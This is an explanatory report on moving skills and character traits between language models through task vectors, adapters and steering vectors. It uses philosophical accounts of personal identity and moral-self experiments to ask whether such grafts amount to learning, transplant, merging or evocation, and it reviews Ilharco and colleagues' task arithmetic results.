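# Task vectors and trait grafts between language models as partial inheritance

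## Models, weights and the three ways of moving a trait

Task vectors and trait grafts are ways of changing a language model by arithmetic, without training it on examples of the new behaviour. Researchers take numbers from a second model, or from a record of a model's internal activity, and add them to the first model or subtract them from it. This can transfer a skill, such as solving mathematics problems, or a character trait, such as agreeableness. The model that supplies the skill or trait is the donor, the model that researchers change is the recipient, and the transfer is a graft.

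The result of moving a trait between models might resemble a skill someone has learned, an organ a patient has received, or a partial merger of the two models. The procedure might also switch on a disposition the recipient already had, in which case the recipient inherited little or nothing. Which comparison fits bears on the older question of whether a character trait depends on the traits around it to be what it is. Any answer has to start with what the procedures move, and the arithmetic for that is fairly simple.

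### Weights, activations and the shared base

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text so far. Its weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while the model runs. Most are in matrices, rectangular tables that turn one list of numbers into another. Some layers also have a bias, a list of numbers that the layer adds to its output whatever the input.

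Activations are the lists of numbers a network computes as it processes a particular text. They differ from token to token, while the weights stay the same. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes a sequence of eleven tokens as eleven passes through the same weights. Each layer adds its contribution to a running list called the residual stream. Researchers who study models' internals treat certain directions in that stream as features. A direction is a fixed pattern of proportions among the numbers, and how far an activation extends along it reflects how prominent the feature is at that point in the text.

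Developers set the weights in stages. Pre-training starts from random numbers and adjusts them using a very large body of general text. Fine-tuning then adjusts them further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as worked mathematics problems or conversations with a helpful assistant. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes the fine-tuned weights as the pre-trained weights plus a change. In ordinary fine-tuning, this change contains as many numbers as the model itself. Two models fine-tuned separately from the same pre-trained model share a base, and this report calls them siblings.

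The shared base matters because adding models weight by weight assumes that each position does the same job in both models. This may not hold for unrelated models, because reordering the units inside a layer, along with their attached weights, leaves the network's function unchanged. Song and Zheng (2026) calculate in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* that a simple network with L hidden layers of n units each has (n!)^L equivalent arrangements. Models that share a base keep its arrangement, but networks that started from different random numbers settle on unrelated ones, and their plain average usually performs catastrophically.

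### Task vectors, adapters and steering

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, introduced the task vector, along with the experiments on adding and subtracting skills that made it well known. The definition is a subtraction, weight by weight:

task vector = fine-tuned weights − base weights

To apply the vector to a model of the same architecture, one adds it with a scaling factor λ:

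new weights = old weights + λ · task vector

When λ = 1 and the old model is the base, the sum is the fine-tuned model. A smaller positive λ adds less of the task vector, and a negative λ subtracts it.

A task vector contains only the changes that fine-tuning made to the donor's weights, so it is not a full copy of the donor. Subtracting the base model's weights removes what the donor learned in pre-training, including its grammar and most of its general knowledge. Everything that changed during fine-tuning remains, whether or not the developers wanted it. A model fine-tuned on mathematics may also have picked up the layout and tone of its examples, and the subtraction does not separate these from the mathematics.

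The vector also depends on where the donor started. Training lowers a measure of error called the loss by moving the weights against its gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. *Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026) shows that after one pass through the data with plain gradient descent, the task vector is exactly the negative gradient at the base, multiplied by the learning rate. For longer training the match is approximate. Because the gradient depends on the starting weights, the same examples would in general give a different vector from a different base.

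An adapter stores such a change more compactly. In LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the method of Hu and colleagues, the pre-trained matrix W stays fixed and training adjusts only two thin matrices, here P and Q, whose product has the same shape as W:

new matrix = W + P·Q

The rank is the narrow dimension that P and Q share. The largest version of GPT-3, which Hu and colleagues used as their example, has square matrices 12,288 numbers wide, with about 151 million numbers each. At rank 4, the two thin matrices together hold about 98,000. With adapters of this rank on only two kinds of matrix, the file for one fine-tuning shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. But every row of a rank-4 update has to be a combination of the same four rows, so an adapter cannot express an arbitrary change.

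Hu and colleagues also point out that one can add the product of an adapter's thin matrices to W, subtract it to recover the original, and then add another adapter's product. Once multiplied out, an adapter is a task vector with zeros for the weights that training didn't change. What follows about task vectors therefore also holds for adapters, provided that one adds the products. Adding the thin matrices before multiplying them creates cross terms that belong to neither adapter.

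Steering leaves the weights alone and changes the activations while the model runs:

new activation = activation + m · v

Here v is a direction and m sets its strength and sign. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) breaks the procedure into choosing a concept, computing a direction for it, and adding that direction at chosen layers during generation. A common way to get v is to record the activations for contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtract one set from the other. Persona vectors, which are directions for character traits, come from a similar comparison.

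If h is the activation entering a layer, changing the layer's weight matrix by ΔW adds ΔW·h, which varies with the text, whereas a steering vector v with multiplier m adds the same m·v for every text. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) varied the strength of weight changes, adapters and steering vectors in two models, Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. In every case, the model's leaning towards the target concept grew roughly in proportion to strength when strength was small, then levelled off. Its ability to produce coherent text that answered the request was best near zero strength and declined as strength rose.

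### A model with two weights

Suppose a model has only two weights, and the base is B = (2, 5). One team fine-tunes it on polite conversation and ends at (3, 4). This will be the recipient. Another team fine-tunes the same base on arithmetic and ends at (4, 6), and this will be the donor. Subtracting the base gives the two task vectors:

r = (3, 4) − (2, 5) = (1, −1)

t = (4, 6) − (2, 5) = (2, 1)

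The recipient is B + r and the donor is B + t. Grafting the donor's arithmetic onto the recipient at full strength means adding t to (3, 4), which gives (5, 5). Adding all of the donor's weights instead would give (7, 10), which includes the common ancestor's weights twice.

Every graft between these siblings that uses one scaling factor per task vector has the form

B + a·r + b·t

where a is how much of the recipient's own departure from the base survives and b is how much of the donor's comes in. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) gives the same sum for any number of tasks, each with its own coefficient.

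| a | b | Weights | As adding | As mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | (3, 4) | the recipient, nothing added | all recipient |
| 0 | 1 | (4, 6) | the base plus the donor's task vector | an exact copy of the donor |
| 1 | 1 | (5, 5) | the recipient plus the donor's task vector | recipient + donor − base |
| 1 | 0.5 | (4, 4.5) | the recipient plus half the donor's task vector | recipient + ½ donor − ½ base |
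| 0.5 | 0.5 | (3.5, 5) | the base plus half of each task vector | the average of recipient and donor |
| 1 | −1 | (1, 3) | the recipient minus the donor's task vector | recipient − donor + base |

The last two columns agree in every row because of an identity that holds for any a and b:

B + a·r + b·t = (1 − a − b)·B + a·(B + r) + b·(B + t)

The left side starts from an ancestor model and adds two task vectors. The right side combines three finished models with coefficients that sum to one. Both give exactly the same weights.

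All these models lie in the plane through the base, the recipient and the donor. This is trivial in a model with two weights, where the plane is the whole space. In a model with 175 billion weights, the plane is an extremely thin slice of the space, and a and b are the only numbers one can choose within it. Some merging methods produce models outside the plane by giving each layer its own coefficient or by deleting part of a task vector before adding it, but the identity still holds for each individual weight.

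The usual graft adds a skill, but it is also a combination of the three models, even though the base has a negative share. It keeps the recipient whole (a = 1) and adds a positive amount b of t, which gives the base a share of −b. Ordinary blends, like those of paint, have no negative shares and lie within the triangle whose corners are the three models. The usual graft always lies outside that triangle, so it is not a simple average. However, the negative share only removes the ancestor that recipient and donor both contain, which any sensible way of combining two descendants would have to do. Researchers also don't use the edge of the triangle to separate adding skills from combining models. Ilharco and colleagues count the half-and-half case as an addition of two task vectors, while noting in an appendix that it equals the uniform average of the two fine-tuned models.

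The mixing description is also the older one. *Task Vector Bases* (2025) traces the practice to earlier work that averaged several models fine-tuned on the same task or interpolated between a pre-trained model and its fine-tuned version. Task arithmetic uses the same sums but describes them differently. The weights are the same under either description, so the arithmetic alone gives no reason to prefer one.

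A network's output is not a linear function of its weights, so B + r + t need not behave like the recipient with skill at arithmetic added. Song and Zheng present a bound that gives some reassurance about averaging. The loss of an evenly averaged model exceeds the mean loss of its two sources by at most a constant times the squared distance between their weights. For siblings, that distance is the length of r − t, which is usually small because fine-tuning tends to change weights only a little. But the bound does not cover the usual graft at a = 1, and low loss on a task does not show that a character trait has transferred intact.

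### When fine-tuning amounts to steering

Steering seems to fall outside this picture, since it never touches the weights. In one case, though, it coincides exactly with a change to them. Write a layer's output as W·h + c, where c is the bias. Steering that output gives

W·h + c + m·v = W·h + (c + m·v)

and the right-hand side is the output of a layer whose bias is c + m·v. A fine-tuning that changed only this bias, by that amount, would have produced the same model for every possible input. Xu and colleagues use this to treat steering as a special case of a weight update. In the notation above, it is a graft from a donor whose task vector is zero everywhere except in one bias.

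*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) notes that a constant offset cannot go into the weight matrices. A change to a matrix contributes ΔW·h, which scales with h, whereas the steering term is constant. The offset therefore has to go into a bias, and a model without one at the relevant place would need one added.

Ordinary fine-tuning can do much more than add a constant vector to a model's activations, but sometimes it does little else. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained adapters on the model Gemma 3 12B. In one task, they trained it to always pick the risky option or always the safe one. They recorded what a single-layer adapter added to the activations at the last twenty tokens of a training example and at the last twenty tokens of an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. In the three tasks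 for which they plot this comparison, the forty added vectors lay almost along one line. Steering vectors trained from scratch did at least as well as the adapters, except on a task with a hidden trigger, where both methods failed the generalisation test.

Wang and colleagues compared the vectors without regard to sign, so their measurement shows only that the vectors lie along a common line, not whether the adapter added the same amount each time. They also extracted a fixed vector from an adapter and used it alone in a task about guessing a numerical function. It matched the adapter in early layers but varied more and generalised less well.

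They hypothesize that the base model already represents the concept, such as risk, and that the adapter only pushes the activations towards it, which would explain why such a small change can have such a large effect. *Evocation* is a convenient name for this possibility, that a graft switches on what the recipient already had. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) reports that trained steering vectors nearly matched full fine-tuning on mathematics problems for most of the models it covers, and interprets this as evidence that the base models already knew how to solve them. That interpretation relies on the working assumption that a steering vector can only amplify existing features, not create new ones, so the result can't be used to support the assumption.

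Steering and weight changes are only partly equivalent when the added term is not constant. In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) consider a broader form of steering, in which the added term may depend on the input, and find that it matches weight changes to a first approximation when both are small. Larger changes do not match. In a simplified layer that outputs its input x plus a processed version of x, fine-tuning the output weights can alter only the processed part, while steering after the layer acts on the sum, so each can produce functions that the other cannot.

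## What learning a skill, receiving a transplant and partly merging each require

The coefficients a and b specify how much of each model's fine-tuning goes into a graft, but not whether the recipient has learned something, received it or partly merged with its source. Someone who takes up chess or receives a kidney gains something from outside, and nobody doubts that they are still the same person, but many people would doubt it if surgeons gave someone another person's memories and temperament. Philosophers of personal identity have worked out in some detail why these cases differ. They wrote about human beings, and some of their arguments depend on pain or on the body, which may have no counterpart in a language model. The conditions they propose can still help identify what evidence would distinguish the three cases in a model.

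### An ability without practice

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that knowing how to do something does not consist in knowing facts about it. If acting intelligently required consulting a rule first, then choosing and applying that rule intelligently would require another rule, and so on without end. For Ryle, knowing how to play chess is a disposition to make legal and sensible moves in positions one has never met. A single good move is little evidence of this ability, because a beginner can make one by luck.

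Ryle also distinguished habits, which drill produces, from skills, which training produces. Each performance of a habit repeats the one before, whereas a skilled person notices mistakes, corrects them and goes on learning.

Suppose a surgeon could implant the ability to play chess overnight. Ryle thought of training as an exercise of the pupil's own judgement, and an implant would skip it. But his tests for whether someone has a skill concern what the person does and would do, not how they acquired the skill. A patient would pass if she woke up able to handle unfamiliar openings, spot her own blunders and improve with play, but not if she could only reproduce memorised games. So on Ryle's tests, the lack of practice is a reason to examine the ability closely, but it does not disqualify it.

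Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, distinguishes versions of the idea that a person continues through memory, character and intention. The narrow version is stricter and requires these to continue through their normal causes. Character can change normally through ageing, deliberate effort or a response to experience, but radical and unwanted changes from direct tampering with the brain break the continuity. On a wider version, any reliable cause is enough. Parfit compares this with artificial eyes that send the right signals down the optic nerve. If seeing requires the normal cause, a person with such eyes does not see, but what she has is just as good as seeing.

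A graft by definition bypasses training on examples, so its cause is always abnormal in this sense. The comparison with learning therefore fails on the narrow version, while on the wide version it depends on whether the recipient uses the new ability as a learner would, which researchers can test.

### Why a brain differs from a kidney

In a transplant, a part of foreign origin works inside a host, and the host remains the same individual. Parfit notes that a person can continue to exist without the same heart, and that a wooden ship is still the same ship after fifty years of repairs have replaced every plank. A transplant requires compatibility because a body may reject a foreign organ, whereas a pupil can learn chess from a teacher without any such match.

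A whole-brain transplant reverses the usual roles of donor and host. Strohminger and Nichols (2014), in *The essential moral self*, cite the philosopher Daniel Dennett's remark that the brain is the only organ one would rather donate than receive. Parfit (1971), in *Personal Identity*, begins with a case from the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker in which surgeons move a brain into someone else's brainless body, and the person who wakes up has the character and apparent memories of the brain's original owner. Parfit expects most people to agree, after some thought, that this person is the original owner.

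A piece of brain is a harder case than an organ. Parfit reports that surgeons had already transplanted brain tissue between mammals when he wrote his book, and that this had proved easier than transplanting a kidney or heart because brains seemed not to reject the tissue. He adds that the tissue could come from a region that is similar enough in everyone. Such a piece could restore a lost function without bringing any of the donor's memories or tastes. A piece of brain therefore differs from an organ only if it carries something distinctive of the donor, and some brain tissue may not.

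Language models have no obvious equivalent of a kidney, since any weight may affect how the model behaves. But a task vector for arithmetic might be interchangeable in the way that tissue is. Grafting it would then look more like a transplant than grafting a vector for a temperament, which might carry something distinctive, even though both vectors come from the same layers.

### Changing a person one switch at a time

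Bernard Williams asked how much of a person's mind one can replace before the person is gone. In "The Self and the Future" (1970), he imagines being told that he will be tortured tomorrow and that someone will wipe his memory first. Losing his memory gives him no reason to stop being afraid. Williams then supposes that his character will change too, and then that he will also be given invented memories. In the next version, the new character and memories will match those of another living person. Finally, the surgeon will copy them from that person's brain, leaving that person unchanged. It doesn't seem reasonable at any stage for him to relax on the grounds that the pain will now be somebody else's.

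The argument suggests that a person survives as long as the brain and body do, whatever happens to the character. It also compares two cases that matter for grafts, one in which the victim's new traits are made up and one in which they are copied from a real person. The victim has the same reason to be afraid in both cases, but only the copied traits could count as inherited from anyone.

Parfit turned Williams's story into a long series of cases that differ only slightly, which he called the Psychological Spectrum. A surgeon has many switches, and each one replaces a little of the patient's mind with a little of Napoleon's. If the surgeon flips the first two, the patient loses a few memories, becomes more bad-tempered and is no longer upset by the sight of killing. If the surgeon flips all of them, the resulting person has no psychological connection with the patient, though the brain is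 the same throughout.

In the Combined Spectrum, surgeons change the body as well. They replace the patient's cells with dissimilar ones, using a record of the actress Greta Garbo at 30. Near one end, the patient comes to enjoy acting and has eyes slightly more like hers. At the other end, the surgeons have destroyed the patient's brain and body and built a replica of Garbo out of new matter. The patient clearly doesn't survive that. So either there is a sharp line where a few more cells and one more small change of character make the difference between life and death, or the question "Will that person be me?" has no answer in the middle of the range. Parfit argues that a sharp line is much harder to believe, particularly because nobody could find it. Asking the patient wouldn't help, since a person's belief about who they are doesn't settle the question.

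It is reasonable to distrust conclusions from such stories. Parfit quotes the logician W. V. Quine's doubts about using science fiction as a philosophical method, and Moore and Gottlieb, in *Never forget where you came from*, ask why a theory of the self that works for realistic events isn't good enough. With language models, though, researchers can build and test any model in the series. The formula from the previous section gives a continuous range of models from the recipient to the donor as *a* falls from 1 to 0 and *b* rises from 0 to 1.

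### What fusion does to two characters

Parfit's 1971 paper describes a more direct kind of merging, in which two people's bodies grow into one while they are unconscious, and one person wakes up. That person can have apparent memories of both lives without conflict, but the two people's characters may conflict. Parfit suggests that compatible features would coexist, while incompatible features would cancel out if they were equally strong. If one was stronger, it would survive in a weaker form.

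His examples are mild. He likes the architect Palladio and means to visit Venice, and the other person likes the painter Giotto and means to visit Padua. The person they become has both tastes and both plans. He also hates red hair and always votes Labour, while the other person loves red hair and always votes Conservative. The person they become is indifferent to red hair and a floating voter.

Parfit gives no numbers, but his rule behaves like addition. Suppose one person's liking for Palladio has strength 5, and the other's liking for Giotto has strength 4. Adding the two characters keeps both likings at full strength, whereas averaging would reduce them to 2.5 and 2, although they never conflicted. If one person dislikes red hair at −3 and the other likes it at +3, the sum is 0, while −5 and +2 would leave a milder dislike of −3. So his fusion is closer to the graft with a = 1 and b =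 1 than to the half-and-half mixture, at least if traits add up as weights do, which they may not. His rule also suggests a specific sign of merging, which is that the recipient's traits should weaken only if they oppose the donor's.

Parfit thinks fusion is neither clearly survival nor clearly a failure to survive. He points out that many people welcome treatments that change some of their characteristics, and that people could choose a fusion partner as carefully as a spouse, perhaps after a trial. In the later book, Parfit (1984) rejects the simple view that keeping half the usual connections must be half as good as ordinary survival, because how much of a character survives does not determine whether the outcome is good. If hypnosis removed someone's laziness and fear of flying, the person would lose connections and be glad of it, but a socialist who lives for Wagner's music should dread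 fusion with a Conservative who hates it.

### Can anyone survive in part?

The main objection to survival by degrees concerns experience. Williams argues that if someone will be in agony tomorrow, that person either will be me or won't be. I can be partly in agony if I am drifting in and out of consciousness, but someone fully conscious of the agony can't be partly me. Pomona College's *Problems of Philosophy Fall 2023* (2023) gives a version without pain. If it could be indeterminate whether I am the same person as Q, who sees a white room, then it could be indeterminate whether I see the room. But that can't be indeterminate, so whether I am Q can't be either.

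Parfit replies that the objection assumes a further fact about who has the experience, beyond all the physical and psychological connections. He compares persons with clubs. A club stops meeting, and years later some of its members start one with the same name and rules. If no rule or law settles whether it is the same club, the question has no answer, even though nobody is missing any information. Likewise, someone in the middle of the Combined Spectrum who knew exactly which connections would hold would know everything about what was going to happen.

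Unlike clubs, people feel pain, and Parfit admits that his view is hard to believe when one applies it to oneself. His case is that anyone who insists on a definite answer has to accept either a sharp line that no one could detect or a separately existing subject, such as a soul, for which he finds no evidence. This will not persuade readers who find it completely obvious that such a subject exists.

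The objection is about who will have an experience, but a graft transfers dispositions. A model could have many of a donor's dispositions whether or not there is always a fact about whose experiences are whose. So we can say that a model has partly inherited a character without claiming that anyone has partly survived.

In "Survival and Identity" (1976), David Lewis offers another way to allow degrees without anyone being partly identical to anyone else. He treats a person as a whole made of brief, mentally connected stages. The whole is identical only to itself, and this identity has no degrees. But two stages can be more or less connected, and a collection of stages can qualify more or less well as one person. Lewis uses the example of Methuselah, who lived for 969 years in the Bible. Over such a life the memories and character of youth would fade, and whether the young and the old Methuselah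 count as one person depends on how strict a standard one sets.

Lewis hoped in this way to agree both with Parfit that mental connections are what matters and with common sense that identity is. Parfit, in *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*, replied that he could not agree with both. Lewis's vocabulary is useful whichever of them is right. Whatever the individual in a language model turns out to be, we can treat the model before and after a graft as two stages and ask how strongly they are connected.

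### Counting connections

Parfit gives a rough way to measure this. Two moments in a person's life are directly connected when, for example, the person remembers at the later one an experience from the earlier one, carries out an intention formed then, or still has a belief or desire held then. Psychological connectedness consists of these direct connections, which can number from one to thousands. Parfit counts it as strong if the number of direct connections over a day is at least half the number that hold over every day in the lives of nearly all actual people.

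Suppose a recipient has 100 dispositions that would all last through an ordinary day if nobody changed the model. A graft that replaces 5 leaves 95, so the result is strongly connected to the recipient. A graft that replaces 60 leaves 40, which is fewer than half, and if all 60 replacements came from the donor, more of the result comes from the donor than from the recipient. It doesn't follow that the recipient has ceased to exist, because Parfit says only that half is enough, and that nobody can define precisely what enough would be.

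The pace of change matters too. Twelve grafts on separate days, each replacing 5 different dispositions, also replace 60 of the original 100, but each day's model is strongly connected to the previous day's. Parfit calls an overlapping chain of strong connectedness psychological continuity, and it holds here if a graft counts as the right kind of cause. It would still hold after twenty such grafts, when none of the original dispositions was left. Parfit (1973) compares continuity to being related, which is equally true of all one's relatives, and connectedness to being closely related.

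Counting replaced dispositions can understate the donor's share when the two models have a common base. Suppose the donor and the recipient already agreed on 95 of the 100 dispositions. Replacing the other 5 would give the recipient exactly the donor's profile, even though 95 carry over from the recipient. Parfit discusses a similar problem, using imaginary people who reproduce by dividing. Quinquagesima, a remote descendant of Eve, inherits general abilities such as speaking and swimming, but none of the features that distinguish Eve from everyone else. He concludes that there are no distinctive connections between them. To estimate the donor's share in a graft, one should therefore count only the dispositions on which the two models differed. Replacing 5 is a complete takeover if the models differed only on those 5, but a small change if they differed on 60.

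### Why a trait may seem to matter more than a skill

Counting dispositions gives each one equal weight, but most people think some matter more than others. Strohminger and Nichols ran five online experiments, with 872 American participants in total, to test which parts of a mind people consider essential to who someone is.

In the first study, 148 people read about Jim, an accountant who has a car accident and needs new brain tissue from a frozen stock. Each person read one of five endings and rated their agreement that the patient was still Jim, from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree). The average was 2.3 when Jim's mind was unchanged, 2.7 when he could no longer recognise objects, 3.7 when he had lost either his memories or all his desires, and 4.8 when he had lost his moral conscience. Nobody who read the version with an unchanged mind said that brain tissue gives a person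 their identity, which fits the idea that foreign tissue alone leaves the host the same individual.

Three of the other experiments compared wider ranges of traits. In one, 209 people rated how much a person would change after taking a pill that permanently removed a single trait. In another, 79 people imagined meeting a friend after forty years and rated how much various changes affected his true self. In the third, 318 people imagined that a man's soul had moved into a new body and judged which traits would go with it. Higher scores mean people tied the trait more closely to the person.

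| Kind of trait | Pill (0–100) | Old friend (0–100) | Soul in a new body (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 60.7 | 62.3 | 4.73 |
| Personality | 51.8 | 45.3 | – |
| Basic cognition | – | 38.1 | – |
| Memories | 39.2 | 36.1 | 4.21 |
| Desires and preferences | 40.4 | 31.1 | 4.14 |
| Perception | 37.7 | 29.7 | 2.36 |
| Bodily traits | – | – | 2.19 |

Losing a skill scored low for how much it changed a person, averaging 29.5 for playing the piano and 20.4 for riding a bicycle, compared with 64.3 for losing empathy. The experiment with the friend is closer to a graft because it includes gains. In that experiment, learning French scored 32.1, becoming honest 61.0 and becoming cruel 70.6. Knowledge of mathematics scored 44.5 in the pill experiment, higher than most skills but well below the moral average.

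The remaining experiment gives some evidence against one possible explanation, that moral traits affect more of what a person does. Strohminger and Nichols asked 118 people which trait of a pair was more likely to survive reincarnation, and people chose every moral trait more often than any other personality trait. They chose "smart" in 38.1 per cent of its comparisons and "wholesome", the least often chosen moral trait, in 58.5 per cent. Rarity does not explain the result either, since people tied the rarer changes in the old friend less closely to his true self.

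The finding has held up fairly well. Feldman and Wong (2025), in *Essential moral self remains unchallenged*, report a successful replication. Heiphetz et al. (2018) describe related evidence that real dementia patients who lose moral faculties seem less like themselves than those who lose memory or other abilities. But according to *Investigating the Moral Self*, the preference for moral information shrinks or disappears in people who score higher on a measure of psychopathy.

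These are judgements about human beings, and they don't establish what identity consists of. The changes also differed in size, since losing one's whole conscience is a larger loss than forgetting how to ride a bicycle. The results do suggest that people are likely to see a model that has become more compassionate as a different character, and one that has become better at mathematics as the same character with a new skill, even if both grafts changed the weights equally. Character traits may also differ from one another in this respect, since "compassionate" won 78.0 per cent of its comparisons in the reincarnation experiment and "outgoing" only 28.0 per cent. An impression that a graft has produced someone new is therefore weak evidence of merging, unless measurements of other traits support it.

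### A disposition that was there already

Learning, transplants and merging all require something new to reach the recipient, whereas evocation needs only a trigger. In a well-known example from embryology, Hans Spemann and Hilde Mangold reported in 1924 that a small piece of one newt embryo, moved to a different part of a second embryo, caused a second body axis to form there. The embryos came from species with different pigmentation, so their cells could be told apart. Much of the additional structure consisted of the host's own cells.

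Evocation is a serious possibility for language models because their pre-training text comes from writers with many temperaments and skills. A recipient may already be able to give both agreeable and hostile answers, and a graft may only change which it gives by default. Wang and colleagues propose a hypothesis of this kind about adapters.

If a simple prompt can produce the same behaviour in the unchanged recipient, the recipient already had the disposition. That alone doesn't prove that the graft works by activating it. Better evidence would come from peculiarities of the donor that are unrelated to the trait in general, such as an odd method of solving a problem or a characteristic mistake. These would identify what came from the donor, as pigment did in the newts. If they appear in the recipient, the graft has transferred some content. Activation becomes more likely if the trait appears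 without them and a direction computed without any donor works equally well.

### Five questions to ask of a graft

The comparisons raise five questions: whether the content came from the donor (source), whether the models have to be related (fit), what else changes (side effects), whether the recipient uses the graft as its own (uptake), and how much of the result is the donor's (proportion). The table shows which answers would favour each reading.

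| Question | Learning a skill | Transplant | Partial merging | Evocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | From the donor, reworked by the recipient | From the donor, largely unaltered | From the donor, alongside what the recipient keeps | Mostly from the recipient |
| Fit | No close relation needed | Needed, or the graft fails | Conflicting traits make the result worse | The recipient must already have the disposition |
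| Side effects | Mainly on related abilities | Few, once the graft works | Opposing traits weaken and other donor traits appear | Traits the recipient already associates with this one appear |
| Uptake | The recipient adapts and corrects the ability | The graft does a fixed job | Traits from both models guide behaviour | Immediate, as with any disposition of its own |
| Proportion | Small | Small | Large | Close to none |

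Some results distinguish a transplant from evocation better than others. A graft that works only between sibling models could be a transplant that needs a compatible recipient. It could also be evoking a disposition the recipient already has, which is more likely between siblings because they inherit the same dispositions from their base model. If a graft worked between unrelated models, that would be evidence against the need for compatibility, but the graft could still be evoking a disposition that both models had learned from similar text.

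Uptake is the best test for separating a learned skill from a transplant, because a chess player adjusts to new opponents while a transplanted heart doesn't get better at pumping blood. It does little to separate learning from evocation, since a recipient would use an evoked ability just as flexibly, so that distinction depends on the ability's source. For merging, the side effects are the most informative, especially any weakening of traits that nobody meant to change.

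The coefficient b doesn't measure the proportion. Adding a small fraction of a task vector may change a model's behaviour a great deal if it triggers a disposition the model already had, and adding the whole vector may change very little if the donor and recipient were already almost alike.

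## Adding and subtracting skills in the first task vector experiments

Ilharco and colleagues introduced task vectors in 2022. They experimented with the language models GPT-2, which dates from 2019, and T5, and much of the work used CLIP, a model that matches pictures to written labels. These experiments are now dated, but later research still relies on the three operations they tried: subtraction, addition and analogy.

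### Subtracting toxicity, digits and traffic signs

In the best-known subtraction experiment, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on online comments with high toxicity scores, then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. They generated a thousand texts from each model, all beginning with "I don't care if this is controversial", and used an automatic classifier to label the toxic ones. The share of toxic texts was 4.8 per cent for the original model, 57 per cent for the fine-tuned donor, and 0.8 per cent for the model after subtraction.

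To see what else had changed, the researchers measured the model's perplexity on Wikipedia articles, which rose from 16.4 to 16.9. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, and a value of 16 means roughly that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely tokens. A random vector of the same size in each layer changed neither toxicity nor perplexity, so the direction of the subtraction mattered. Training the model directly to get worse at predicting toxic comments stopped the toxic outputs but left the model unusable, with a perplexity above ten billion.

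The rise in perplexity was small partly because Ilharco and colleagues limited it. They tried scaling factors from 0 to 1 and reported the largest one that kept perplexity within 0.5 points of the original. The result therefore shows how much toxicity they could remove within that limit, but not whether the model also became blander or less willing to argue, since perplexity on encyclopedia articles would hardly reveal that.

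They ran the same test with CLIP on eight recognition tasks, including handwritten digits, traffic signs and satellite photographs. Subtracting a task's vector from the largest version of CLIP cut accuracy on that task from 64.8 to 19.0 per cent on average. Accuracy on the control, a general collection of photographs called ImageNet, fell from 75.5 to 72.9 per cent. As before, they used the strongest subtraction that kept at least 95 per cent of the control accuracy. Subtracting a random vector lowered ImageNet accuracy by the same amount but reduced accuracy on the eight tasks only to 60.9 per cent, so the damage from the task vector was largely specific to its task.

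It is less clear that CLIP forgot anything. On handwritten digits, accuracy fell from 76.4 to 2.7 per cent. A model that could no longer read the ten digits would still guess right about 10 per cent of the time. For accuracy to fall so far below that, CLIP's answers must still depend on which digit is in the picture. The subtraction seems to have steered CLIP away from the right answer without erasing its ability to tell digits apart.

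### Adding specialists together

In the addition experiments, Ilharco and colleagues added several task vectors to one CLIP model and divided its accuracy on each task by that of a specialist for that task. With two vectors, the combined models kept an average of 98.9 per cent of the specialists' accuracy. With all eight, the best combined model kept 91.2 per cent, whereas a single model trained on the eight tasks together kept 99.4 per cent. Scaling factors between 0.3 and 0.5 often worked about best, so a typical sum contained less than half of each specialist's change. *Task Vector Bases* notes that performance often degrades further as the number of tasks grows.

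When the scaling factor was 0.5, the sum was a plain average of two specialists. The combined model's accuracy then closely matched the accuracy from running both specialists separately and averaging their predictions, with a correlation of 0.99 across pairs. This similarity is close to what partial merging would predict for abilities that don't conflict.

Other people's models were much less useful as donors. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned T5 on four language tasks, which raised its average score from 57.1 to 78.1. They then tried adding task vectors from 427 compatible models in a public repository to the fine-tuned T5, and used data held back from training to pick the best donor and scaling factor for each task. This raised the average only to 78.6.

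### Completing an analogy

The third operation combines three task vectors to stand in for a fourth that nobody has trained. If A is to B as C is to D, the formula is

τ(D) ≈ τ(C) + τ(B) − τ(A)

where τ stands for a task vector. To obtain a vector for recognising kings, take A as woman, B as man and C as queen. The difference between the vectors for man and woman should contain whatever separates the two categories, and adding it to the vector for queen should give something close to king.

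Ilharco and colleagues collected fifty photographs of each category. CLIP's pre-training data included many images of kings, so they named the king category "something", which brought the original model's accuracy on kings to zero. After they added the combined vector, the largest CLIP model labelled every king correctly and the smallest labelled 30 per cent correctly. ImageNet accuracy fell by about one percentage point for both models.

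This result is striking because the model never trained on a picture of a king under the new label. But it scored zero at the start because the label was unfamiliar, not because it couldn't recognise kings, so the graft may only have attached the label to an ability CLIP already had, which would be evocation. The reported scores also cover only kings and ImageNet, so they wouldn't show whether the model had started calling queens "something" as well.

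### Why the vectors interfere so little

Ilharco and colleagues found that task vectors for different tasks were usually close to orthogonal, or at right angles, and suggested that this was why the vectors could be added with little interference. The largest exceptions were pairs of vectors for related tasks, such as reading handwritten digits and reading house numbers. However, two unrelated directions are almost always close to orthogonal in a space with hundreds of millions of dimensions. Orthogonal changes to the weights can also interfere, because the model processes each picture using both.

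Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, stated the condition in terms of what the model does, and called it weight disentanglement. Write f(x; w) for the output of a model with weights w on an input x, and B for the base. For two tasks with separate sets of inputs, the condition is

f(x; B + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂) = f(x; B + α₁τ₁) if x belongs to task 1

f(x; B + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂) = f(x; B + α₂τ₂) if x belongs to task 2

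f(x; B + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂) = f(x; B) for any other x

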